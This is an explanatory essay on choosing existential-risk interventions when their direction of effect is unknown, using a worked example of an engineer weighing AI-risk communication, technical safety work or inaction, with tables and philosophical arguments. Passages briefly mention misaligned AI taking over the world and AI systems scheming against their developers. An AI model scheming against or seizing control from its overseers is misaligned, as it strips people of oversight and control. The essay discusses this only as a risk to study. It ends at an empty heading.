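# Choosing how to reduce existential risk when the effects of interventions are poorly understood

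## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) quotes. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want to lower such a risk rarely have good evidence about what their efforts would do. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can count how often a given measure prevented extinction. Without a track record, people have to rely on arguments about how a measure would work, and for many proposed measures someone has a plausible argument that the measure makes things worse.

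Suppose a software engineer is worried about the risk from advanced AI and has three years she could spend working on it. She has three options. She can do nothing about the risk and continue her ordinary career. She can communicate with the public, which means writing, speaking and organising so that voters and officials know about the danger and press for precautions. Or she can do technical safety work, which means researching methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend and for catching them when they don't. Doing nothing is a serious option because both kinds of work might raise the risk.

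### Credence, expected value and direction

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with credences about an action's possible outcomes can calculate its expected value, which is the average of those outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.7 that a certain campaign would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 millionths, and a credence of 0.3 that it would raise that probability by 4 millionths. Counting reductions as positive, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4, or +0.2 millionths. If her credence in success were 0.6, the expected value would be −0.4 millionths, and at two thirds it would be zero.

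The two sums differ in the direction of the expected effect, that is, in whether the campaign lowers or raises the risk. Not knowing the size of the effect often does little harm to a decision. If the engineer were sure that the campaign would lower the risk by somewhere between 1 and 100 millionths, she could prefer it to doing nothing without narrowing the range, though she might need to narrow it to compare the campaign with something else. Not knowing the direction is worse, because then she can't tell whether the campaign is better than doing nothing. An action backfires when it raises the risk it was meant to lower.

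Even a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone saves over 8,000 lives in expectation, because more than eight billion people are alive. Nick Beckstead, whom Kruus also quotes, calculated that if humanity can expect to last 10 billion years, the same reduction adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Figures like these draw people to the work, but raising the risk by one millionth loses the same 10,000 years. The high stakes therefore make it important to know whether an intervention raises or lowers the risk, but they don't help determine which it does.

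The calculation for the campaign used a single credence in success, 0.7, but the engineer's evidence may not support so exact a number. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence does not single out one assignment of probabilities, a rational person should have imprecise credences, which they represent by a set of assignments. The engineer might admit every credence in success from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of the campaign then runs from −1 to +0.8 millionths, so she has no overall verdict on whether it is positive or negative. Imprecision differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone whose credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5 is very unsure how it will land, but her credence is precise. Philosophers disagree about how to choose with a set of probabilities. Under one proposal, the maximality rule, an option is ruled out only if some alternative has higher expected value under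 every assignment in the set.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Much of the debate about acting in ignorance of consequences goes back to James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. An MIT course handout, *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, breaks his argument into steps. Many morally important acts affect which people will later exist, and a very large number of trivial acts are among the causes of such acts. The effects then spread through everything those people do, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences, almost nobody can tell whether any such act was right, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. But people plainly can tell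 that this decision was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that nobody can have a credence much above 0.5 that even helping an old lady across the road will turn out for the best. Stopping to help delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then lives a different life, with effects of its own. Greaves rejects the reply that these effects fade with time, because the number of altered identities grows from one generation to the next. She also rejects the reply that good and bad effects cancel out, because they do so only partly. If each effect is independent and as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of the net total grows with the square root of the number of effects,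 so four times as many effects leave a net total about twice as large.

Greaves addresses this problem by comparing expected values. For any story in which helping the old lady across the road leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly matching and equally plausible story in which walking past her does. With equal credence in both stories, their contributions to the difference in expected value cancel exactly. The choice then depends on the foreseeable effect, which is that the old lady crosses safely. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves considers harmless.

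Greaves's reply depends on a version of the principle of indifference, which says that a person should give equal credence to possibilities her evidence does not distinguish. In its general form the principle leads to contradictions. If all I know is that you are about to take a book from your shelf, I should apparently give a credence of one half to its being red, because it is either red or not. But if I list ten possible colours, I should apparently give red a credence of one tenth. Lenman and many others reject the principle for this reason. Greaves answers that the paradox shows only that the principle needs restricting, and that anyone who trusts the statistics of medical trials already relies on a restricted form of it. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), grants that the principle has no independent defence but holds that practical rationality as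 a whole would fail without it. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), instead uses statistical theory to argue that there is good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that one can act on those patterns. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's division between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

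The engineer can leave that dispute unresolved, because her difficulty is of the complex kind, where Greaves herself thinks indifference is no use. A choice between two acts involves complex cluelessness when it meets three conditions:

1. The person has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be much better.
2. She also has some reasons to think this of the other act.
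3. It is unclear how she should weigh the two sets of reasons.

Greaves illustrates the conditions with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators justify its high ranking by counting the deaths it prevents among children under five. But preventing a child's death also changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population. This effect could outweigh the benefit to the child, and whether it is good or bad is unknown. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's political worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may do less to provide them and citizens may do less to demand them.

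None of these considerations is matched by an equivalent one on the other side. The case for thinking the world overpopulated draws on different facts from the case for thinking it underpopulated, and no sensible principle obliges a person to hold a credence of exactly one half whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive. The same is true of the engineer's choice. Public attention might bring precautions, or it might bring more investment in the dangerous technology. Safety research might supply methods that developers lack, or it might make their systems more useful and so speed up their development. She has to weigh these different kinds of effects against each other without a common measure.

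It is unclear how much trouble this causes. Greaves calls this half of her paper tentative. She explores imprecise credences as a model of complex cluelessness, but allows that the orthodox answer may be correct, which is to settle on precise credences somehow and then compare expected values. She also points out that her three conditions hold for a government deciding whether to go to war and for a person deciding which job to take or whether to have children. Most people make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily and don't feel paralysed, so either would-be altruists are overreacting or the three conditions miss whatever makes their predicament feel special. This is awkward for anyone who thinks complex cluelessness should stop people from acting. However, a person who takes the wrong job usually finds out, while the engineer is less likely to learn whether the three years were well spent.

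### Unawareness

In the bednet case, we at least know what the competing reasons are. A person may also have failed to think of some consequences, or have thought of them only in outline. This is called unawareness, and it is the central concern of *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). For example, "a misaligned AI takes over the world" describes any future in which an AI with goals its developers did not intend takes control. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans one per cent of the reachable universe. These futures differ enormously in value, so anyone who puts a single value on "a misaligned AI takes over" has to assume how likely each version is.

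Even this much is impossible for consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni's example is a person who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then learns of a new worry, that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. She should obviously take the worry into account, but it is unclear whether she should also become more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of, and by how much. The possibilities she has thought of are not a random sample, because they reflect her interests, her reading and the people she talks to. A preference for action may also make her quicker to notice how action helps.

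Unawareness can produce complex cluelessness, but either can occur without the other. Two arguments may be impossible to weigh against each other even for someone who understands both thoroughly. Someone choosing a birthday present is unaware of many of its consequences, but this doesn't make choosing one difficult.

### Worthwhile outcomes and effective actions

An action can disappoint because its goal was not worth reaching or because it doesn't serve the goal. DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, has a term for avoiding each problem. A goal has outcome robustness if changing the targeted variable in the intended direction would be good on balance. An action has implementation robustness if it changes that variable in the intended direction without also changing other things in ways that might outweigh the gain.

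It is uncertain how much good preventing extinction would do. Kruus points out that the usual estimates of what is at stake assume that future lives will be good on average for millions or billions of years, while forecasts in most fields become unreliable within decades. If people were wholly ignorant of the far future's net value, with good and bad futures equally likely, its expected value would be zero. The benefit of preventing extinction would then be roughly the lives of the people it would have killed, and some global health charities would do more good per dollar. Kruus's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and this result requires total ignorance, which he defends only as plausible. DiGiovanni also questions whether a future in which humans settle space is better than one in which misaligned AI systems do. The engineer, however, wants to prevent catastrophe, if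 only for the sake of people now alive, so for her purposes the value of preventing it is settled.

Implementation, meaning whether an intervention works as intended, remains very uncertain. AI safety work might increase the risk it addresses, for instance by making AI companies complacent. Or it might reduce that risk but increase another, such as DiGiovanni's example of a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. He warns that people easily judge an intervention robust because its goal is robust, without considering implementation. This mistake is especially tempting with existential risk because preventing the end of the world is about as good as a goal could be.

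### Three options in three situations

A small example with invented numbers compares the engineer's options. Each entry shows how much three years of the engineer's work would reduce the probability of existential catastrophe, in millionths. A negative entry means that the work would raise the probability.

| Option | Situation A: safety methods are missing and would be used | Situation B: methods go unused without public pressure | Situation C: attention and research both speed up the danger |
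|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate with the public | +1 | +8 | −6 |
| Do technical safety work | +6 | −2 | −3 |

In Situation A, developers would gladly adopt better safety methods, but the methods don't exist yet, so the world needs more research, and publicity helps only a little. In Situation B, safety methods exist, but developers don't use them until voters and officials insist. Public pressure does a great deal of good there, while further research does slight harm, because its by-products help developers build more powerful systems and its safety results go unused. In Situation C, publicity attracts money and competitors to AI, and research makes the systems more useful, so both bring the danger sooner.

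Technical work is therefore the best option in A, communication in B and doing nothing in C. The row for doing nothing is all zeros because it is the baseline for the other two rows, not because the risk is zero or because nothing else changes while the engineer continues her career. The entries cover catastrophe from every cause, so they already include side effects such as a greater danger of war.

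If the engineer knew which situation she was in, she could find the answer in the table, but she has only credences. Precise credences would be three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and imprecise ones would be a whole set of such triples. She faces complex cluelessness if she has substantial reasons for thinking she is in B, quite different reasons for thinking she is in C, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her unawareness is harder to show in a table. There may be a Situation D that nobody has thought of, or one of the three columns may combine futures in which the same three years of work have opposite effects.

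## Acting on the best available estimate

The orthodox answer to the engineer's problem is that she should give each situation a precise credence anyway, calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest, even if the difference is small. She doesn't have to think her numbers are exact, or even write them down. She can act as if she had them, assuming that with enough thought she could state a credence for anything her decision depends on. The main reason is that she can't avoid choosing. The three years will pass whatever she does, and if she doesn't compare the options she will still take one of them, probably out of habit.

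Depending on her credences, any of the three options can come out best:

| Credences in A, B and C | Communicate with the public | Do technical safety work | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | +1.0 | +0.33 | Communicate |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | +0.3 | +1.7 | Technical work |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −1.8 | −1.0 | Do nothing |

In the middle row, for example, technical work is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or +1.7 millionths. In the last row both kinds of work raise the risk on average, so she should continue her ordinary career.

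Small differences in credence can change which option is best. Suppose she thinks A and B equally likely. Communication is then worth +0.09 if her credence in C is 0.42 and −0.12 if it is 0.44, while technical work is slightly harmful either way. Few people could say which of those two credences is theirs. A defender of best estimates can reply that this hardly matters, because options with nearly equal expected value are nearly as good as each other. If her credence ought to be 0.44 and she acts on 0.42, she loses 0.12 millionths in expectation. The problem is more serious when informed people's credences differ widely. Someone with the credences in the last row thinks that a colleague who takes up technical work based on the middle row is losing a full millionth in expectation, and neither may have evidence that would persuade the other.

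### How much imprecision the case can bear

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. AI safety is one of their main examples, both for donors and for a graduate choosing a career. They admit that there is little objective guidance on the key numbers, but they think the range of reasonable disagreement about AI is too narrow to change their conclusion. To test this, they calculate how pessimistic someone would have to be for the argument to fail. In one example, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, the probability of a catastrophe from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion of careful spending removes 0.001 per cent of that probability. The spending then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than bednets achieve. They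 call this combination unreasonable, and think that nobody with imprecise credences could reasonably include it in her set of credences. They conclude that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case, although they are less sure of this than of the claim about precise credences.

The numbers in that calculation all concern the size of the effect, but the engineer is unsure of its direction. Greaves and MacAskill say that safety work might well have its intended effect, and that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". That may be true, but an intervention that would probably help can still have a negative expected value, as communication does with a credence of 0.44 in Situation C.

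They also consider the problem of unawareness. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They answer that a person can add a catch-all to her list, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and treat it like any other possibility. Thinking harder might change the value she assigns it, but so might any new information, and her decision can still be rational given the information she had.

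In the engineer's table, the catch-all is Situation D. Suppose she starts from the middle row, gives D a credence of 0.2 and scales her other credences down proportionally. If technical work makes no difference on average in D, the expected value of technical work falls from +1.7 to +1.36 millionths, and it remains the best option. Doing nothing would be better only if technical work averaged below −6.8 millionths in D, which is worse than any entry in the table. The catch-all is therefore harmless if she can roughly estimate the average value of technical work in D. DiGiovanni denies that she can and concludes that she has no reason to rank any option above another.

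### Five defences of the best guess

Defenders of best guesses reply that this argument would rule out ordinary decisions too. Nobody can list every way that eating a sandwich might go wrong, so if a person may still eat lunch, she may also act on a guess about the far future. DiGiovanni answers that people understand the mechanisms of eating and have a long record of harmless meals. Understanding the mechanisms doesn't help much, since the worry is about mechanisms they have missed, but the record does. Someone who has eaten 10,000 sandwiches unharmed has evidence about the total danger from every cause, including causes she has never imagined, because those would have hurt her too. Defenders point out that she has never eaten this particular sandwich, so she too must assume that the past is relevant. But she is assuming much less than the engineer, who has no record of 10,000 attempts to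 prevent extinction and their results. The comparison shows that unawareness alone doesn't rule out best guesses, but not that the engineer's guess contains any information.

Another defence is that people can have good reasons without being able to say what they are. Suppose a traveller is dying in a desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers him a lift in return for $100 on arrival. Under most formal theories of rational choice, a selfish traveller would have no reason to pay once he was safe, so the driver sees this in his face and leaves him there. Ordinary people promise to pay, get the lift and keep the promise, though they could not state the theory that justifies it. Similarly, mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians have seen many conjectures proved or refuted, and everybody has seen what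 happens to people who break promises. The engineer could train her judgement in the same way about whether campaigns change laws or companies adopt new methods, but not about whether those changes lower the probability of extinction.

A more theoretical hope is that someone will work out how to reason under unawareness. People revised their beliefs sensibly before Bayes's theorem appeared in 1763, and researchers have made some progress on logical induction, which concerns how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to statements it can't yet prove. Defenders of this view suggest a test case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which some patterns, called spaceships, travel across the grid. In the test, horizontal spaceships of a certain type count as good and vertical ones as bad, and an observer sees only a small square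 of a large grid. Defenders conjecture that she can predict better than chance whether the whole grid will contain more good than bad. Nobody has proved this, and someone choosing an intervention would have to solve the harder problem of predicting how switching one cell would change the total. Defenders also think that if a solution exists, evolution has probably given people an approximation to it. But evolution could do that only for judgements that affected survival and reproduction, and judgements about the distant future did not.

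Defenders also argue that predictability is a matter of degree, from dice through geopolitics to the far future, with no obvious place to draw a line. Geopolitical forecasters give precise probabilities even though something nobody thought of could always happen, and some of them do better than others. If the lack of direct evidence about the far future made forecasts worthless, they say, then success in predicting events up to 2025 would be no evidence that we can predict events in 2027. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but forecasts can lose accuracy gradually and still become too unreliable to use. Unlike most forecasters, the engineer needs to estimate the difference her work makes to an outcome, and she will observe at most one of the two futures she is comparing.

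The remaining claim is that unknown effects cancel in expectation. Suppose Alice has two piles of heavy objects that nobody else can see, and asks which would sink if she put them on a balance. She is right-handed, which might have led her to put more on the right, but she reads from left to right, which might have led her to put more on the left. The piles almost certainly differ in weight, yet it seems reasonable to expect no tilt on average. Critics answer that if the reasons balanced, any trivial addition should decide which side we expect to sink, even dust blown from one pile to the other. DiGiovanni makes a similar point with the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which has nearly 34,000 signatures. Someone who has no idea whether a pause would lower the risk would hardly make up her mind because the number rose to 40,000.

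A defender can say that the extra signatures are evidence, provided the number grew faster than the engineer expected, and that they feel indecisive only because each further hour of thought moves her credence more than 6,000 signatures do. This coherently describes a credence that is precise but unstable, but it also means that her career may depend on the day she stops thinking. The piles are an example of what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, because almost nothing distinguishes left from right. The same is roughly true of effects that nobody has conceived of, so it is fair to assume that they cancel out and to put the value of Situation D near zero, unless she has some reason to think that they lean one way. The cancellation argument doesn't help her with Situations B and C, where her cluelessness is complex.

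### Odds barely above even

People who work on AI risk can be very unsure whether their work helps or harms. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, and now works at the AI company Anthropic, in which he has a large financial stake through his wife. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined safety project was more like 60 per cent likely to do good or more like 51 per cent. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51/49, approaching "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount.

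Karnofsky's reasons for doubt apply even to research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers. The method might catch on, displace a better one and then fail. It might work but leave people believing that they had solved the problem. It might help a small group of humans seize power by making their AI systems obedient. A researcher might also do good work but antagonize an influential official. He thinks that people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that each new consideration brings the odds of doing good rather than harm closer to even.

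Much of this pessimism comes from judging actions by their effects over billions of years. Wiblin suggested that the odds for the better projects might be 60/40 if people looked back after 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky broadly agreed that such odds are more reasonable when the aim is narrower. The engineer, who only wants to prevent a catastrophe, has a fairly narrow aim. Wiblin added that most projects will probably make no difference.

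The expected-value rule can favour a project even when it is almost as likely to raise existential risk as to lower it. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 5 millionths and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is 0.1 millionths, or about 800 lives, which under the rule is ample reason to go ahead. But if the harm would be 5 per cent larger than the benefit, the expected value is negative. At such odds, a decision-maker has to know the relative sizes of benefit and harm to within a few per cent, and nobody knows them that precisely.

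Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work in the world would surely be better than a 51/49 bet. Karnofsky agreed, because noise averages out over many projects. If each project independently had a 51 per cent chance of doing good, and all had effects of the same size, a hundred or so would have about a 58 per cent chance of doing good on balance, and ten thousand would have about a 98 per cent chance. However, the projects aren't fully independent, and adding more of them doesn't average out the mistakes they share. If the world is in Situation C, ten thousand projects do harm together.

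### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even someone whose estimates are unbiased will usually overestimate the option she chooses. Suppose she compares ten projects, none of which has any effect, and her estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of one millionth. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +1.5 millionths, and she will pick that project because its error happened to be large and favourable. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more options and noisier estimates, and estimates of effects on existential risk are among the noisiest.

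An evaluator can correct each estimate by combining it with a prior, which is what she would have expected of projects of this kind before examining this one. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected figure is a weighted average of the estimate and the mean of the prior. The weight on the estimate is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If errors are typically three times as large as the real differences between projects, their variance is nine times as large, so the weight is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

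Suppose she estimates a project's effect at +5 millionths, but projects of its kind do slight harm on average, so the prior mean is −1 millionth. If she gives her estimate a weight of 0.1, the corrected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4 millionths, and she should leave the project alone. She would need to give the estimate a weight of more than one sixth before acting on it. If the prior mean is zero instead, the corrected value is +0.5 millionths, and it stays positive for any weight above zero. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to do nothing only if she also has grounds for thinking that such projects tend to backfire.

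The correction can also change which project ranks first. With a prior mean of zero, a project estimated at +2 with a weight of 0.5 ends up at +1, ahead of the project estimated at +5 with a weight of 0.1, which ends up at +0.5. Someone who corrects her estimates will tend to prefer work whose effects she understands better. She still has to choose the prior, and how much weight her estimates deserve depends on how well people predict which interventions work.

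### Weighing science against engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, does a full calculation of this kind to assess whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year.

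He estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent and accounts for about 56 per cent of a year's normal gain in life expectancy. These benefits arrive after 74 years, because it takes about 20 years to turn discoveries into technology and another 54 for the technology to reach an average person. But the year of science also brings a "time of perils" forward by one year. He dates this period from about 2038, when engineered pandemics become a greater danger. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, which reduces the weight of later effects.

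In a simplified version of the calculation, a parent has a child who will be born just as the perils begin, and also cares about a future grandchild. An extra year of peril raises the child's probability of death by *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild never lives, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The grandchild's life is better by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health. The expected loss equals these gains when *d* is half their sum, or about 0.2 per cent. In the fuller models, losses and gains are equal when *d* is between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent.

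Clancy estimates the actual danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) exchanged arguments with specialists. He had forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, and he made many assumptions of his own to derive yearly risks from them. Each range in the table covers two versions of his model, one that treats health realistically and a simpler one that makes science look more valuable.

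| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of $1 spent on science, as a multiple of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 to 326 | 48 to 239 |
| Added yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of the present world's wellbeing | about 19,000 to 91,000 | about 95 to 470 |

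The multiples in the second row leave out the loss of humanity's long-run future. Without that loss, science is clearly worth having, since even the experts' figure for added deaths is well below the break-even point. If extinction is included, the answer depends on whose forecast one accepts and how much the future is worth. If the long-run future is worth 10,000 years of the present world's wellbeing, a pause is better on the experts' figures, but science is better on the superforecasters'. The two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about 140, even after the groups argued with each other, and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

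Someone who follows the best-estimate rule would probably give some credence to both the experts and the superforecasters. If they gave each group equal credence, the formula would put the threshold at roughly 230 years in the realistic version and 1,100 in the simpler one. Both figures are much closer to the experts' thresholds than to the superforecasters', because the average of two very unequal risks depends mostly on the larger one. Beckstead's 10 billion years of expected civilisation would exceed every threshold in the table, so anyone who accepts that figure and values those years like present ones should prefer a pause even on the superforecasters' estimate.

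The model's structure matters as much as its inputs. In the main version, the perils last until something else transforms the world, so starting them a year early adds a year of danger. But science might also end the perils, for instance through better vaccines, in which case faster science would bring forward both their start and their end. Clancy finds some support for this in the forecasts. Leaving aside futures that AI or some other catastrophe transforms first, the experts' answers imply that the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity falls from 0.41 per cent before 2050 to 0.13 per cent afterwards. If science causes most of that fall, speeding up science could be worthwhile even on the experts' figures, but the forecasters did not say how much of the fall they credit to science.

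## The argument that no option can be ranked above another

The best-estimate rule needs a single set of credences, but the engineer may think several are reasonable. Suppose she can't choose between the three weightings in the previous section. Under the maximality rule, she keeps all three and may choose any option unless some alternative has higher expected value under every weighting.

To apply the rule, she compares the options in pairs. The column headings give her credences in Situations A, B and C, and each entry is a difference in expected value, in millionths of existential risk averted.

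| Comparison | Equal credences | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication minus doing nothing | +1.0 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Technical work minus doing nothing | +0.33 | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Communication minus technical work | +0.67 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

Every row has both positive and negative entries, so no option beats another under every weighting, and the rule permits all three.

The rule does forbid some options. If she ran the campaign carelessly, so that it did half as much good in Situations A and B and just as much harm in C, it would be worth less than a careful campaign under every weighting, and she ought not to run it that way. The deadlock depends heavily on which weightings count as reasonable, not on uncertainty alone. Doing nothing is permitted only because of the last, pessimistic weighting. If she found a reason to reject that weighting, both kinds of work would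 beat doing nothing under the other two, and the rule would forbid doing nothing, though it still wouldn't rank communication against technical work.

### Why a small bonus does not break the deadlock

Someone who can't rank two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging them exactly equally good, so any small improvement to one would make it the better option. Suppose a donor offers the engineer free advertising, which would improve the effect of communication by 0.1 millionths in every situation. The expected values of communication under the three weightings rise to +1.1, +0.4 and −1.7. If she had been indifferent between communication and doing nothing, she should now communicate. But communication is still worse than doing nothing under the last weighting, so she still can't rank them. The advertising would have to add more than 1.8 millionths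 to put communication ahead under all three.

DiGiovanni points out that an option that beats doing nothing need not be preferable to one that doesn't. Suppose a small project is worth +0.2 under every weighting. It beats doing nothing, but she has no reason to prefer it to technical work, which is worth +1.7 under the middle weighting and −1.0 under the last. Now suppose the project uses money that would otherwise pay a colleague to do technical work. Its net value would be 0.2 − 1.7 = −1.5 under the middle weighting and 0.2 + 1.0 = +1.2 under the last. She could no longer say that the project was better than doing nothing, even though she couldn't rank the work it displaced above doing nothing either.

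### Mogensen's two charities

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies the maximality rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that anyone who wants to do the most good should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

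Mogensen replies that this conclusion holds only if all else is equal. Almost all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from possible effects over thousands or millions of years, such as effects on the chance of human extinction. Greaves's point about bednets and population matters here because population affects the natural environment and the pace of innovation, and through them the chance of extinction. The change in that chance is probably minute, but with the whole future at stake, it outweighs a child's life in the calculation. Even the effect of bednets on population is uncertain, because some studies find that births fall enough to offset the deaths averted and others find that they don't. Mogensen thinks the evidence is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of credences will include at least one assignment under which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, someone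 who follows the maximality rule and cares only about the total good is not required to prefer either gift to the other.

The argument depends on how widely her credences should spread, and Mogensen admits that he can't prove they should spread widely enough to prevent her from ranking the charities. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how imprecise credences should match the evidence. The proposal that they should cover every chance the evidence leaves open faces a counterexample. If you draw a coin from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner equally biased towards the other side, the coin could have any bias, but your credence in heads should be exactly one half. Without a theory, Mogensen appeals to intuition, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the credences are narrow enough to rank the charities.

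Mogensen expects the same problem to affect work aimed directly at human survival, such as efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology and AI. He thinks nobody has good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aim, and he doesn't expect anyone to get it, because the effects unfold over periods too long to observe. People therefore rely on intuitive conjectures, which have a poor record in fields where someone could check them. The engineer could find out whether her campaign made voters more worried, and perhaps whether it helped to pass a law, but not whether the law made extinction less likely. Still, a lack of evidence that campaigns work isn't evidence that they backfire. Mogensen says only that we should doubt whether the maximality rule will ever require such work, and that the comparison needs further study.

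He is also less committed to the conclusion than the argument might suggest. He is inclined to agree with the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. But he can't find a decision theory that supports those priorities, takes the long term seriously and doesn't understate the uncertainty.

### Other rules for a set of credences

Someone who accepts imprecise credences could try to break the deadlock by changing the decision rule. Under what Mogensen calls the liberal rule, an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one weighting. This is stricter than the maximality rule, which can permit an option that is never best. But it rules out none of the engineer's three options, because communication is best under equal credences, technical work under the middle weighting and doing nothing under the last.

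Mogensen has another reason to resist the liberal rule. Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet with known chances. No single probability for black makes both choices best, so the liberal rule forbids the combination, while the maximality rule permits it. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to prefer known chances therefore has some reason to favour maximality.

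A more cautious rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value. For the engineer, the lowest values are 0 for doing nothing, −1.0 for technical work and −1.8 for communication, so she would do nothing. Mogensen objects that this much pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't rationally required. The result also depends on her table recording changes relative to doing nothing, which automatically gives doing nothing a lowest value of zero.

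### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni argues for a more general conclusion than Mogensen's, that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He calls a reason impartial if it counts the welfare of everyone the action affects, however distant in space or time. His argument has three premises, one normative, one conceptual and one empirical.

If the engineer prefers technical work to doing nothing on impartial grounds, the normative premise requires her to argue that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both, would give technical work the higher expected value. She doesn't have to do the sum herself. But she can't simply cite a rule of thumb such as "try to prevent disasters", because she would still need some reason to think that following it leads to better consequences overall.

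According to the conceptual premise, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no argument that the idealised sum would favour technical work, favour doing nothing or favour neither. Both a precise number and an unsupported guess about which option is ahead would then be arbitrary. Her understanding is too coarse, according to DiGiovanni, when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

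The empirical premise is that everyone's understanding of total consequences is this coarse for any pair of actions. Part of the evidence is that past discoveries have reversed the apparent effects of some actions. For instance, telling people that farmed animals are intelligent seems a good way to reduce suffering, but people may respond by eating a larger number of smaller, less intelligent animals. DiGiovanni infers that more such reversals remain to be discovered, though nobody knows how many or which actions they will affect.

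This is the most ambitious of the premises because it has to hold for every pair of actions. One counterexample would refute the general conclusion, although a contrived one wouldn't help the engineer. The careless campaign looks like a counterexample because it is worse than the careful campaign under every weighting, but that result depends on the invented numbers. Two real campaigns would reach different people and provoke different reactions, and DiGiovanni would say that the engineer can't foresee how all those differences balance.

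### Calculating a set of expected values

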